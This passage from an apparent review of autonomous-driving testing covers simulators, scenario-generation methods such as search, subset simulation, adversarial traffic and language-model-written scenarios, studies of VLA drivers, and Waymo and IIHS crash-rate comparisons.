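Few of these studies compare simulated driving with real driving. *Bench2ADVLM* had its four VLMs drive two kinds of small robot car on a model road. OmniDrive did best, as it had in CARLA, completing 82% of the route on one vehicle and 86% on the other. But EM-VLM4AD beat DriveLM on both vehicles, although DriveLM had the higher average driving score in simulation. The robots only had to follow a lane, so this is weak evidence about how well CARLA predicts the behaviour of full-size cars in traffic.

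*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests of models on recordings from a real vehicle after further training in simulation. Before this training, AutoVLA's planned trajectories avoided collisions in 55.9% of cases. Training on fixed scenes raised this to 74.0%, while closed-loop training raised it only to 57.5%. The paper suggests that the simulator was partly responsible because it carried out only the first point of each planned trajectory, so the model got little feedback on the rest. The test on recordings was open-loop and scored the whole trajectory, which favoured training on fixed scenes. The result still shows that a minor design choice in a simulator can affect what a model learns.

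Unlike a real car, a simulator can also pause while the model computes its next action. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four general-purpose models drove a real Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of traffic cones, and the car could keep moving while the model computed. Each model had up to three attempts. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. These models weren't built for driving, but computing delays affect any VLA. A car at 40 km/h travels two metres while Alpamayo 2 Edge computes, and a simulator that waits for the model leaves out that movement.

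#### Scenes that could not happen

A game engine keeps simulating a pedestrian who is hidden behind a van, whereas a world model has to generate them again when they reappear. It may generate a different person, bring them back too late or leave them out. It can also generate physically impossible motion. If the car fails in such a scene, engineers may waste time on a problem that doesn't exist. A pass can be worse, because the real scene might be harder.

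NVIDIA's setup limits this problem because AlpaSim tracks every object and OmniDreams only produces the images. The scoring program can use AlpaSim's positions to check whether the car hit anyone. But the images still have to match those positions. If AlpaSim places a pedestrian beside the van and OmniDreams doesn't draw them, the car could hit someone who never appeared in its images.

NVIDIA checked for such mismatches by running existing vehicle and lane detectors on images from 1,000 test clips. The fast version of OmniDreams scored 0.400 for vehicle detection and a slower offline version scored 0.378, so the speed-up didn't make the images worse by this measure. To find out how accurate the images are, testers would also need the detector's score on the original recordings and a separate result for half-hidden pedestrians.

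An unusual scene can still be realistic. Waymo's snow-covered street with palm trees is physically possible, and a car should be able to drive there. But generating many such scenes in a simulator doesn't show how often they occur in reality, so the number of passed tests can't be converted directly into a crash rate.

### When one model drives, simulates and judges

Even a realistic simulator can miss a fault that it shares with the driving system. Waymo has described its Driver, Simulator and Critic as adaptations of one foundation model. Suppose the Driver brakes too late for one in 1,000 half-hidden pedestrians, and the Critic fails to flag one in 100 cases of late braking. If their errors are independent, late braking goes undetected in one encounter in 100,000. If the Critic misses the same pedestrians as the Driver, the figure is one in 1,000.

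Waymo says that its Critic searches real and simulated miles for poor driving, including unsafe behaviour, traffic offences and uncomfortable braking. It sends difficult cases to human engineers. Separating judging from driving in this way is useful even if the underlying models are related. For example, the Critic can examine a whole drive afterwards, when the pedestrian is in full view, while the Driver had to decide when only the pedestrian's shoulder was visible. Outsiders would need to know how often the two make the same mistakes, but Waymo hasn't published a measurement of this.

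The risk is smaller for collisions in simulation, because the simulator stores every road user's position and a simple program can detect a collision without a Critic. The risk is greater for behaviour that looks acceptable because nothing went wrong, such as passing the van at 40 km/h when nobody steps out. In that case, the Critic has to recognise that someone could have stepped out.

The Simulator may also be more independent of the Driver than Waymo's description of the three models suggests. The Simulator's World Model, which generates the simulated environments, builds on Genie 3, while the Driver's VLM builds on Gemini. If the two models have different weaknesses, the Simulator is more likely to generate scenes that the Driver handles badly. But Genie 3 and Gemini both come from Google, so their training data may overlap.

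NVIDIA built a driving model from OmniDreams, which links driver and simulator even more closely. This model also came first in NuRec, so its lead can't be due only to being tested in OmniDreams. That could still give it a smaller advantage, which testers could look for by checking whether its lead over Alpamayo is larger in OmniDreams than in NuRec.

The framework that Topan and colleagues describe makes such comparisons easier by letting testers replace the driver, the simulator or the scoring program without changing the other two. They could run the same car past the van in CARLA, NuRec and OmniDreams, and have both a rule-based program and human reviewers judge its speed. If the car slows down in only one simulator, engineers have a reason to investigate. Agreement among the simulators is weaker evidence, since all three could leave out the same kind of pedestrian. Waymo has run tens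 of billions of simulated miles but still maintains that nothing replaces driving without a human in the car, partly because simulations may simplify situations that occur on the road.

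## Generating the test scenarios

A simulator can run the delivery-van scene thousands of times, but the tester has to decide what happens in each run. Any working car will pass if the pedestrian always steps out 50 metres ahead, and every car will fail if the distance is always two metres. Most research on scenario generation is about finding the informative versions in between.

### From a description to a single run

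Testers describe scenarios at three levels: functional, logical and concrete (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*). A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario turns the description into parameters with ranges and, ideally, probabilities. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter so a simulator can run it.

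| Level | The van scene |
|---|---|
| Functional | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van as a car approaches |
| Logical | The van stands 0.5–2 m from the car's path. The pedestrian walks at 0.5–2.5 m/s and appears when the car is 5–50 m away |
| Concrete | The van stands 1.5 m from the path. The pedestrian walks at 1 m/s and appears when the car is 30 m away |

Testers turned to scenario-based testing around 2017, after RAND calculated how many miles of road driving would be needed to support a safety claim (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

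A tester can lose the most information when turning the words of a scenario into parameters. The logical scenario above has no parameter for the colour of the pedestrian's coat, so adding runs can't reveal that a model misses pedestrians in dark coats. This gap matters more for a VLA that works from camera images than for a planner that receives a list of positions.

### Sampling from recorded traffic

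The most direct way to choose concrete scenarios is to copy the frequencies of real traffic:

1. Search recorded drives for every pass of a parked vehicle with a pedestrian nearby.
2. Measure the parameters in each case, such as walking speed and distance.
3. Fit a joint probability distribution to the measurements.
4. Draw concrete scenarios from it, run them, and count the failures.

The distribution has to be joint because the parameters are related. People probably walk faster when a car is close, so a tester who draws walking speed and the car's distance separately will generate too many slow walkers in front of close cars.

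This method gives a failure probability for ordinary traffic, but nearly all the runs are harmless. Importance sampling is one remedy. Another is subset simulation, which splits a rare failure into a chain of more common steps:

*P*(crash) = *P*(TTC < 2 s) × *P*(TTC < 1 s | TTC < 2 s) × *P*(crash | TTC < 1 s)

Here TTC is the smallest time to collision in a run. After each step, the tester keeps the runs that came close enough to a crash and varies them slightly to produce the next batch. If a crash has a probability of one in a million, six steps that each keep one run in ten will reach it. At 1,000 runs per step, that takes 6,000 runs, whereas plain sampling would need a million on average to see one crash.

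In *From Research to Practice*, a review from May, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 papers on testing end-to-end systems to 21 practitioners at one long-established car company. (Two of the four authors work at Volvo Cars, but the paper doesn't name the company.) The practitioners said they already used techniques similar to subset simulation. Their main difficulty was the number of parameters, since even simple scenes need many. The subset-simulation paper they discussed used car-following traffic and treated the driving system as a black box, so it doesn't show how well the method works on a VLA's camera images.

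#### CriticalScenes

Recorded traffic contains few emergencies, so *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) creates them from uneventful drives. The program picks a point on the recorded car's future path and plans a drivable route that brings another vehicle there at the same moment. It then plans an escape for the car, by braking or swerving. It rejects a moving head-on threat if the car has no room to swerve.

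The program made 1,060 attempts to generate scenarios from 53 reconstructed scenes, and 979 produced a feasible collision course. The researchers selected 259 of these for variety and accepted 188 after checking the images and geometry. They used 100 of the accepted scenarios to retrain two end-to-end planners, then tested both in NeuroNCAP. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, while UniAD's fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

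UniAD's result is a useful warning because retraining had greatly improved its offline scores. On 20 held-out scenarios, the average distance between its planned position after three seconds and the reference fell from 16.77 m to 1.99 m. SparseDrive's gain may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers kept the version from the training round with the best closed-loop performance. Neither planner is a foundation model. All the threats were vehicles, so testing how a planner responds to a pedestrian behind a van would require new scenarios.

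### Searching for a crash

A tester who wants failures rather than frequencies can let each run guide the next:

1. Start with a few concrete scenarios.
2. Run them and give each a score that falls as the danger rises.
3. Keep the scenario with the lowest score.
4. Change (mutate) one or more of its parameters to produce new scenarios.
5. Repeat until the car crashes or the computing budget runs out.

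Suppose the car passes the van at 40 km/h (*v* = 11.1 m/s) and has a hidden fault: it ignores pedestrians until they are in its path. Let *g* be the gap between the van and the car's path, *w* the walking speed, and *d* the car's distance when the pedestrian appears at the van's edge. The pedestrian needs *g*/*w* seconds to reach the car's path, and the car keeps its speed until then. The time to collision when they get there is

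*TTC* = *d*/*v* − *g*/*w*

The search minimises this score. It ignores negative values, which mean the car has already gone past. With a delay of 0.19 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 10.9 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian if the score is between zero and about 0.98 seconds.

| Round | Gap *g* | Walking speed *w* | Distance *d* | TTC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 40 m | 2.60 s | Stops easily |
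| 1 | 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 35 m | 1.65 s | Stops, kept |
| 2 | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 35 m | 2.15 s | Stops easily |
| 2 | 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 30 m | 1.20 s | Stops 2.4 m short, kept |
| 3 | 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 25 m | 0.75 s | Hits the pedestrian at 22 km/h |
| 3 | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 12 m | 0.58 s | Hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h |

In the second round, a faster pedestrian was less dangerous because they entered the car's path when the car was further away. The third round produced two crashes, and the search would rank the second crash first because its score is lower.

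#### Could a competent driver have avoided it?

Before reporting either crash, the tester should run the same scene with a competent driver. A driver who reacts one second after the pedestrian appears and also brakes at 7 m/s² needs 19.9 m to stop from 40 km/h. In the first crash, this driver would stop 5 m short of the pedestrian, so the crash exposes a fault in the car. In the second, the pedestrian appears only 12 m ahead, and the driver would hit them too.

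The second crash may still be useful as a test, because a more cautious reference driver would slow down beside the van and avoid it. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *CrashDojo* that failing to find a safe response doesn't prove a crash was inevitable. The driver in this example can only brake, but a real driver might have steered around the pedestrian.

Some methods calculate the boundary directly. CCTest, one of the methods in the industry review, uses braking distances and acceleration limits to construct the hardest scenarios that a car could still manage. In the van scene, the hardest case that a driver at 40 km/h could manage is a pedestrian appearing about 20 m ahead. The practitioners Song and colleagues consulted considered this approach highly valuable, because two versions of a driving system differ most clearly near the limit.

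#### When the score gives no direction

With three parameters, a tester could try every combination of ten values each in 1,000 runs. Searching is worthwhile when there are many more parameters, provided that the score indicates which changes to try next. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) uses a broad search to find conflicts and then a second search that mutates only the most critical scenario, scoring each version by how close it comes to a crash.

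This kind of guidance can fail with neural networks. If a model brakes perfectly for everyone except people in dark coats, its runs get no more dangerous as the coat gets darker, until suddenly the car doesn't brake at all. A search guided by time to collision would be no better than guessing how dark to make the coat. The model's confidence might give an earlier signal, if it falls before the braking fails.

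Search can still work on foundation models. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* found substantially more failures with search than with random testing, in both open-source and industrial systems. But those models interpret scenes inside the cabin and don't drive the car.

### SafePlanner: 520 hazards and 15 causes

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran a search of this kind on Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source software for Level 4 driving. Apollo is modular, and the researchers used its code to guide the tests. Its planner sorts traffic into 14 kinds of scene, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. The researchers found 80 possible transitions between scenes and could test 30. They combined these with the behaviour of one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction, to produce 712 starting scenarios. They then mutated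 that vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed.

Each run's score combined three averages: the distance to the other vehicle, the distance from the lane's centre, and the angle between the car and its lane. An average can hide a near miss that lasts half a second, so the lowest time to collision would probably be a better measure of crash risk.

#### What counts as a failure

A test oracle is a rule for deciding whether a run failed. SafePlanner has three: the car hits something, stands still for too long, or fails its mission by not reaching the destination in time or not completing an emergency manoeuvre. Of 20,635 runs, 520 failed by at least one rule.

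At least 407 of Apollo's 520 "hazardous behaviours" belong to categories in which the car got stuck or failed its mission rather than crashed. Some of these failures are still dangerous, including 54 cases in which the car didn't make an emergency stop.

A car would also pass the three rules if it drove by the van at 40 km/h and nobody stepped out. Testers could add a speed limit beside parked vans, but they would have to justify the number. A metamorphic test avoids this by comparing two runs. If the tester moves the van closer to the lane, the car shouldn't drive faster, whatever the right speed is. One paper in the industry review, CoCoMagic, uses metamorphic rules to find where a new software version behaves worse than the old one. The practitioners thought it could help with regression testing, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work.

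#### Counting causes instead of crashes

Kim and colleagues grouped the 520 failures into 156 distinct cases and then into 15 root causes by hand. One cause accounted for 88 failures. Counting every failing run would therefore reward a search that keeps finding the same fault.

The causes were often specific. In one case, the planner allowed a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were less than 3.8 m apart. The measured distance was 3.88 m, so the car never changed lanes, and it gave no warning. In another, the planner detected a stopped vehicle in time, but a routine that optimised the path for comfort kept the car from braking fully. The researchers patched four of the 15 causes, and the failures resulting from those four disappeared.

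This kind of diagnosis relied on Apollo's internal messages, such as its reason for stopping. A VLA has no comparable record, and the reasons it writes may not be what controlled the driving. A tester can group its failures by what happened, for example "braked late for a half-hidden person", but can't be sure that two crashes in one group have the same cause. Hodge and colleagues automate some of this grouping by clustering scenarios on their simulation scores and text descriptions to find shared triggering conditions.

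After developers fix a fault, near-duplicates of the scenario that exposed it can test whether the fix generalizes. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) takes one known failure, extracts the pattern that caused it, and uses a language model to propose versions with different actors, routes and weather. The fix is too narrow if, for example, the car now stops for the original pedestrian but still hits one in the rain.

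### Adversarial traffic

When a search generates the scenario, it fixes the pedestrian's movements before the run starts. If the car slows down earlier than expected, the planned encounter may never happen. An adversarial pedestrian can respond by waiting behind a van until the car speeds up again.

Reinforcement learning can train such a pedestrian. At each time step, a small network receives the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian and chooses the pedestrian's next movement. After the run, the training program calculates a reward such as

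reward = *C* − *λU*

where *C* is 1 if there was a collision and 0 otherwise, *U* measures how implausibly the pedestrian moved, and *λ* sets the penalty for it. The program adjusts the network to make well-rewarded movements more likely and starts another run. After thousands of runs, the pedestrian has learned when this particular car is easiest to hit.

The penalty is essential because the pedestrian may otherwise learn to sprint into the side of a passing car. The practitioners in the industry review don't use adversarial pedestrians yet, but they thought these could enrich their scenario sets. They were more doubtful about two methods that train an adversary to make the car violate requirements such as a speed limit, because the resulting scenes could be unrealistic.

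*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) keeps the scene more realistic by making only a few road users adversarial while the rest drive normally. It also filters out sudden jumps in position and other events that are better explained as simulator errors.

*CrashDojo* addresses a further problem. An adversary free to do anything may turn one test into another, for example by braking hard when the tester wanted it to cut in. Jing and colleagues therefore use accident statistics and the road layout to choose a vehicle, a manoeuvre and its timing before the run. An optimisation program, rather than a trained adversary, then adjusts the vehicle's path every half second in response to the car under test, without changing the manoeuvre. They compared *CrashDojo* with an earlier method, SAFE-SIM, on 200 scenes with five planners. *CrashDojo* caused at least as many collisions with the chosen vehicle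 in three of four comparisons, and its vehicle left the road less often in all four.

These planners receive the positions of road users, not camera images, so a VLA would need a renderer. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) adds one. It first runs ordinary traffic, then picks a dangerous but plausible path for a nearby vehicle and repeats the run with realistic generated images, which let the researchers test an end-to-end driver. The practitioners were interested in the generated images but worried about the complexity of combining so many programs.

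### Language models as scenario writers

A crash report, a traffic rule or a hazard analysis is already a functional scenario, or close to one. Language models can do the tedious work of turning it into a program that a simulator can run. The usual procedure is:

1. Give the model the source text, for example "the pedestrian emerged from in front of a parked van".
2. Have it list the road, actors, movements and weather in a fixed format.
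3. Translate the list into code, often in Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes.
4. Compile and run the code, and return any error messages to the model for repair.
5. Check that the scene still matches the source, then vary its parameters with a search.

*TrafficAlign* (Tu, Niu and Zhang, 2026) describes several earlier systems of this kind. TARGET starts from the rules in driving handbooks, ScenicNL from crash reports, and ChatScene uses a language model's general knowledge to generate dangerous scenes.

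Hazard analyses can also supply scenarios. An STPA table might contain the unsafe control action "brakes too late for a person in the lane", which a model can expand into scenes with different hiding places for the person. Hodge and colleagues built a related tool that runs on a laptop and starts from a system's safety requirements. One language model proposes a scenario and a second criticises it. After the simulation, the tool either tries something similar to a promising failure or explores a new kind of scene. It also keeps a record linking each scenario to a requirement, which is useful for ISO 21448. However, its scenarios consist of obstacles and waypoints, so a carmaker would still have to add traffic.

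#### TrafficAlign

Tu and colleagues wanted scenarios that resemble the traffic of a particular place. They took 261 driving videos from six regions, including Los Angeles and Yellowstone, and sampled one frame every 15 seconds. One language model described each frame, and another translated the description into a formal language for checking. The researchers then trained a small model on the checked descriptions. This model wrote 40 scenarios for each region. A search tried 50 variants of each scenario and kept the two that were hardest for a stand-in driver.

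Test drivers crashed in 85.2% to 93.3% of these runs, depending on the region, compared with 82.5% for ChatScene. For Los Angeles, the crash rate was 89.4% with the best general language model that had no training on local videos, so that training added about four percentage points.

The drivers were small networks trained by reinforcement learning, with only four inputs: distance to the next waypoint, speed, rate of turning, and a signal for a vehicle ahead. A driver that receives no information about pedestrians will hit many of them, so these collision rates are little evidence of how hard the scenes would be for a VLA. A high collision rate also doesn't show that the scenes are good tests unless someone checks that the crashes were avoidable.

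The claim that the scenarios are realistic also needs qualifying. The initial descriptions may match Los Angeles traffic, but the search keeps only the two hardest of 50 variants, and these are no longer typical of the city. The program also samples frames at regular intervals, so it will rarely catch someone stepping out from behind a van, a weakness that Tu and colleagues acknowledge.

Training the drivers on the new scenarios lowered their collision rate by 21 to 36 percentage points, but they still crashed in at least 60% of the test scenes.

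#### SPHINX

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) bases its scenes on a driving model's own mistakes, rather than asking a language model for scenes that are dangerous in general. The researchers record which parts of the image influence the driving model's steering, how uncertain it is, and how abruptly its controls change. A VLM uses this record to diagnose the failure, for example as a late reaction to an oncoming car. A language model then writes scenes that require the missing skill, and the researchers retrain the driving model on them. The table shows how often four driving models completed a set of critical scenes without an offence, before and after retraining with scenes from three generators.

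| Driver | Before | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22.1% | 41.9% | 57.5% | 85.7% |
| TransFuser | 31.0% | 49.8% | 65.3% | 88.3% |
| TCP | 37.1% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 93.4% |
| RAP-ResNet | 30.8% | 52.9% | 68.2% | 92.1% |

These gains are impressive but probably overstate SPHINX's advantage, because the test set pools scenes from all three generators, including SPHINX itself. It is also unclear which scenes the team allowed. SPHINX is supposed to reject traffic that breaks the rules, and the paper gives a vehicle driving the wrong way as an example of an unfair scene, yet "wrong-way driver" is one of the five test categories.

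*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), which used NeuroNCAP as a separate test, gives better support for targeting a planner's weaknesses. Training on scenes aimed at each planner cut SparseDrive's collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. Training on dangerous scenes that weren't aimed at a particular planner lowered SparseDrive's rate to 19.1% but did not lower DiffusionDrive's, which was 38.8%.

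SparseDrive's starting rate here, 28.0%, is about half the 52.7% that *CriticalScenes* reports for the original model on the same benchmark. The two studies must have set up the test differently, so only the changes within each study are worth comparing. None of the driving systems in either study, or in *SPHINX*, is a VLA. *SPHINX* uses foundation models to write the tests and diagnose the failures, not to drive.

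#### FaultGene

Language models can also write tests for hardware faults, which ISO 26262 covers. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) starts with a working Scenic program and a description of a fault, such as a camera that drops one frame in ten. A 14-billion-parameter language model then rewrites the program so that the fault occurs at the right moment. Yuan and Kurdahi trained the model on 600 combinations of scenario and fault, after correcting its early attempts using tests on real car computers connected to a simulator.

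On 200 new combinations, they compared the trained generator with a language model that had a single attempt and no special training:

| System under test | Generator | Compiled | Ran, if compiled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | One-shot model | 68% | 81% | 55% |
| Modular | FaultGene | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| End-to-end | One-shot model | 71% | 74% | 53% |
| End-to-end | FaultGene | 94% | 90% | 85% |

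The last column, the product of the two before it, is the most useful for a tester. Almost half of the one-shot model's attempts were unusable, often because of syntax errors or overlapping vehicles, compared with about one in seven or fewer for FaultGene.

A program that runs may still test the wrong thing, so Yuan and Kurdahi also compared FaultGene's tests with tests engineers wrote by hand. In both sets, missing camera frames affected overtaking most. But with 10% of frames missing, the modular car completed 54.6% of overtaking runs in the handwritten tests and 62.3% in FaultGene's. The generated tests were therefore too easy in the case where the car was weakest.

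The end-to-end system was PilotNet, a simple network that keeps a car in its lane. The results show that FaultGene can write working tests for an end-to-end system, but they don't show how a VLA behaves when its camera drops frames. A VLA that uses several past images might cope better than PilotNet, or it might misjudge how fast a pedestrian is moving.

FaultGene's biggest benefit is faster preparation, which the researchers estimate takes ten minutes per fault type instead of 12 hours. Running the tests takes as long as before, so 1,000 runs with 20 fault types would take 203 hours in total instead of 440.

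### Foundation models under test

The clearest results for foundation-model drivers come from a much simpler method than any of these generators. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) edits real recordings by inserting a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car where the recorded vehicle would arrive in 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. This gives 12 concrete scenarios per recording, with no search. An ordinary object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, so they were easy to see.

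The team tested four VLAs and two world-action models, which are driving models built on video generators. For AutoVLA, ReCogDrive and the two world-action models, seeing the object raised the share of safe plans by less than six percentage points in every condition. The two Alpamayo models did better, but 62% of plans were still unsafe in the best case, which was Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds away.

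Most of these crashes were avoidable. A car at 40 km/h travels 22 metres in two seconds, but it needs only half that distance to stop if it brakes hard after a short delay. When Theodoridis and colleagues excluded collisions that braking at 8 m/s² could not have prevented, the models' improvement barely changed. In tests with inserted pedestrians, the Alpamayo models usually mentioned the hazard in their written reasons but mostly failed to act on it.

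The test is open-loop, so it doesn't show whether a car that starts braking too gently would brake harder a moment later. Closed-loop attacks on foundation-model drivers exist, but Teymoorianfard and colleagues attacked Alpamayo's text input rather than the traffic in their 50 simulated clips. A natural next step would be to run a search like the one in the van example on Alpamayo in a realistic simulator, repeating each scenario several times because the model's output varies.

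### How much of the road have the tests covered?

After 10,000 generated runs, a tester still has to judge whether that is enough. Practitioners in the industry review ranked this question, for end-to-end systems, joint first among 12. Research has mostly focused on generating critical scenarios, which was the subject of 16 of the 17 papers that Song and colleagues selected from 1,389. Only one was about completeness.

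Code coverage is one possible measure, though it means little for a neural network. SafePlanner's runs exercised 63% of the decisions in Apollo's planner, and engineers can at least use the coverage results to see which branches to try next.

Testers can measure coverage of the parameters instead. With ten parameters of ten values each, they can't run every combination, but they can easily cover every pair of values. There are 45 pairs of parameters with 100 combinations each, or 4,500 in total. Each run covers 45 of these, so testers need at least 100 runs, and in practice somewhat more. These runs will catch a fault that occurs whenever a dark coat and a dark van appear together. They could miss a fault that also requires dusk, because they don't have to include every combination of three values.

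The carmaker collects real driving data and measures how much of the scenario space its tests cover. The one paper on completeness describes a similar approach, which finds recorded examples of each driving skill, such as changing lanes, and generates plausible variations. The practitioners liked it but could not say what level of coverage to aim for, what level is achievable, how to measure it meaningfully, or how it relates to safety. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that every earlier survey they reviewed described the lack of standard measures of scenario quality as a problem. The practitioners are also limited in what they can try because many of the company's scenarios are recordings that its tools can't yet modify.

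The Good–Turing estimate offers a partial answer. It divides the number of causes seen exactly once by the number of failures to estimate the chance that the next failure will have a new cause. In SafePlanner's results, all 15 causes appeared at least twice, so the estimate is zero. The rule assumes a random sample, which the search wasn't, but the search had probably found most of what it could find. However, it could only find faults involving one other vehicle travelling in the same direction, so its scenarios never included a pedestrian behind a van.

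## Crash rates, recalls and investigations of deployed fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company says that at that scale, pedestrians regularly appear from behind parked cars, so the van scene now occurs on real roads as well as in simulators. Researchers can compare the cars' crash rate with that of human drivers and study individual failures that led to investigations and recalls.

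### How Waymo works out the human crash rate

US operators of automated vehicles must report crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, they had to report almost any contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. People seldom call the police about such minor collisions, so comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records would make the robotaxis look much more dangerous than they are. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed.

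Waymo estimates the human crash rate by combining police records with official mileage estimates for the areas where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then weights the result by where its own cars drive. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If robotaxis do 70% of their driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 4.8. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 3 would be slightly above the unweighted human average, but almost 40% below the rate for people driving in the same places.

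Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust the weighting for the time of day because the mileage estimates are annual averages.

Another correction accounts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and correcting for this raises the human injury crash rate by almost half (1/0.68 = 1.47). The unreported share may differ between cities. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

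The comparison also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, the mileage total includes both drivers' miles, so the crash total should include both vehicles. In 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States involved 10.5 million vehicles, so dividing crashes by mileage gives a human rate only a little over half the correct one.

### Injuries

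The table shows Waymo's results through June 2026, in crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The precision of these figures depends mostly on how many crashes Waymo had. The first row implies about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,024. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. The last row implies three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58, so its interval is wider, at about 85% to 99%.

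Missing records could also change the serious-injury figure. Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

Waymo's cars avoided the most injury crashes at intersections, where they had 15 with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The largest percentage reduction, 97%, was in single-vehicle crashes, and the smallest, 48%, was in front-to-rear crashes.

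Peer-reviewed results cover fewer miles than these figures. The latest journal paper that Waymo lists, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), analysed 56.7 million miles. InsideEVs reports that the paper found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, the same reduction as in the newer data. Journals have reviewed the method and an earlier, smaller set of results, although Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes Waymo's results for more than 220 million miles as peer-reviewed.

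### A check by the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers, tested Waymo's claims without assuming how many crashes people fail to report. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each automated-vehicle crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads, 22% met this standard or might have. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these.

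Over about 50 million miles, this gave Waymo a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same regions. That is a 68% reduction, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The result for San Francisco looks much weaker, with only 35% fewer crashes than human drivers. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain this, and the study's numbers support that explanation. Injuries occurred in 53% of the recorded human crashes in San Francisco but only 29% of those in Phoenix. This difference is more likely to come from minor crashes missing from San Francisco's police records than from more violent crashes there. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human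 rate, but this figure is based on two crashes and means very little.

The study can't yet confirm Waymo's claim for pedestrians. It found one police-reportable crash between a driverless Waymo and a pedestrian. This is an estimated 76% reduction compared with human drivers, but the interval runs from a 97% reduction to a 69% increase. For cyclists, the study estimated 19% more crashes than human drivers, based on three cases, with an even wider interval.

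### Objections to the comparison

The transport writer David Zipper argued in Bloomberg that we still don't know whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. One of his objections, according to Gizmodo, is that much of the data comes from the companies themselves. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the difference is far too large to dismiss.

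Misreporting by Waymo seems unlikely to explain its lower rate of injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged the crashes themselves, although they relied on Waymo's mileage and mostly on accounts written by the operators. To cancel out a 68% reduction, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage threefold or hide about two thirds of its police-reportable crashes from a regulator with the power to investigate, and neither seems plausible.

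Zipper's argument about robotaxis in general is much stronger. Operators don't have to publish their mileage, and only Waymo does so voluntarily, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

Empty cars also complicate injury comparisons, because fewer people can get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect across several operators. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human-driven ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven crashes.

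This doesn't explain why Waymo's cars have fewer crashes. An empty robotaxi is also just as dangerous to a pedestrian as a full one, and Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved. It adds that airbag deployments, which occur whether or not the car is occupied, show a similar reduction.

The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo defends including them because it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving that people actually do. That is a reasonable aim, but beating this average doesn't make a car safe enough, as Teoh and colleagues also point out. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter benchmark, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so researchers can't calculate their crash rate. Simulated reference drivers such as NIEON and ReD are the practical alternative.

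### Traps in the federal crash data

Researchers can easily overcount crashes if they use NHTSA's crash files without cleaning them. Jang began with 3,773 reports on automated vehicles and, after removing updates, duplicates and ineligible cases, was left with 2,668 separate incidents. Some crashes appear twice because two companies had to report them.

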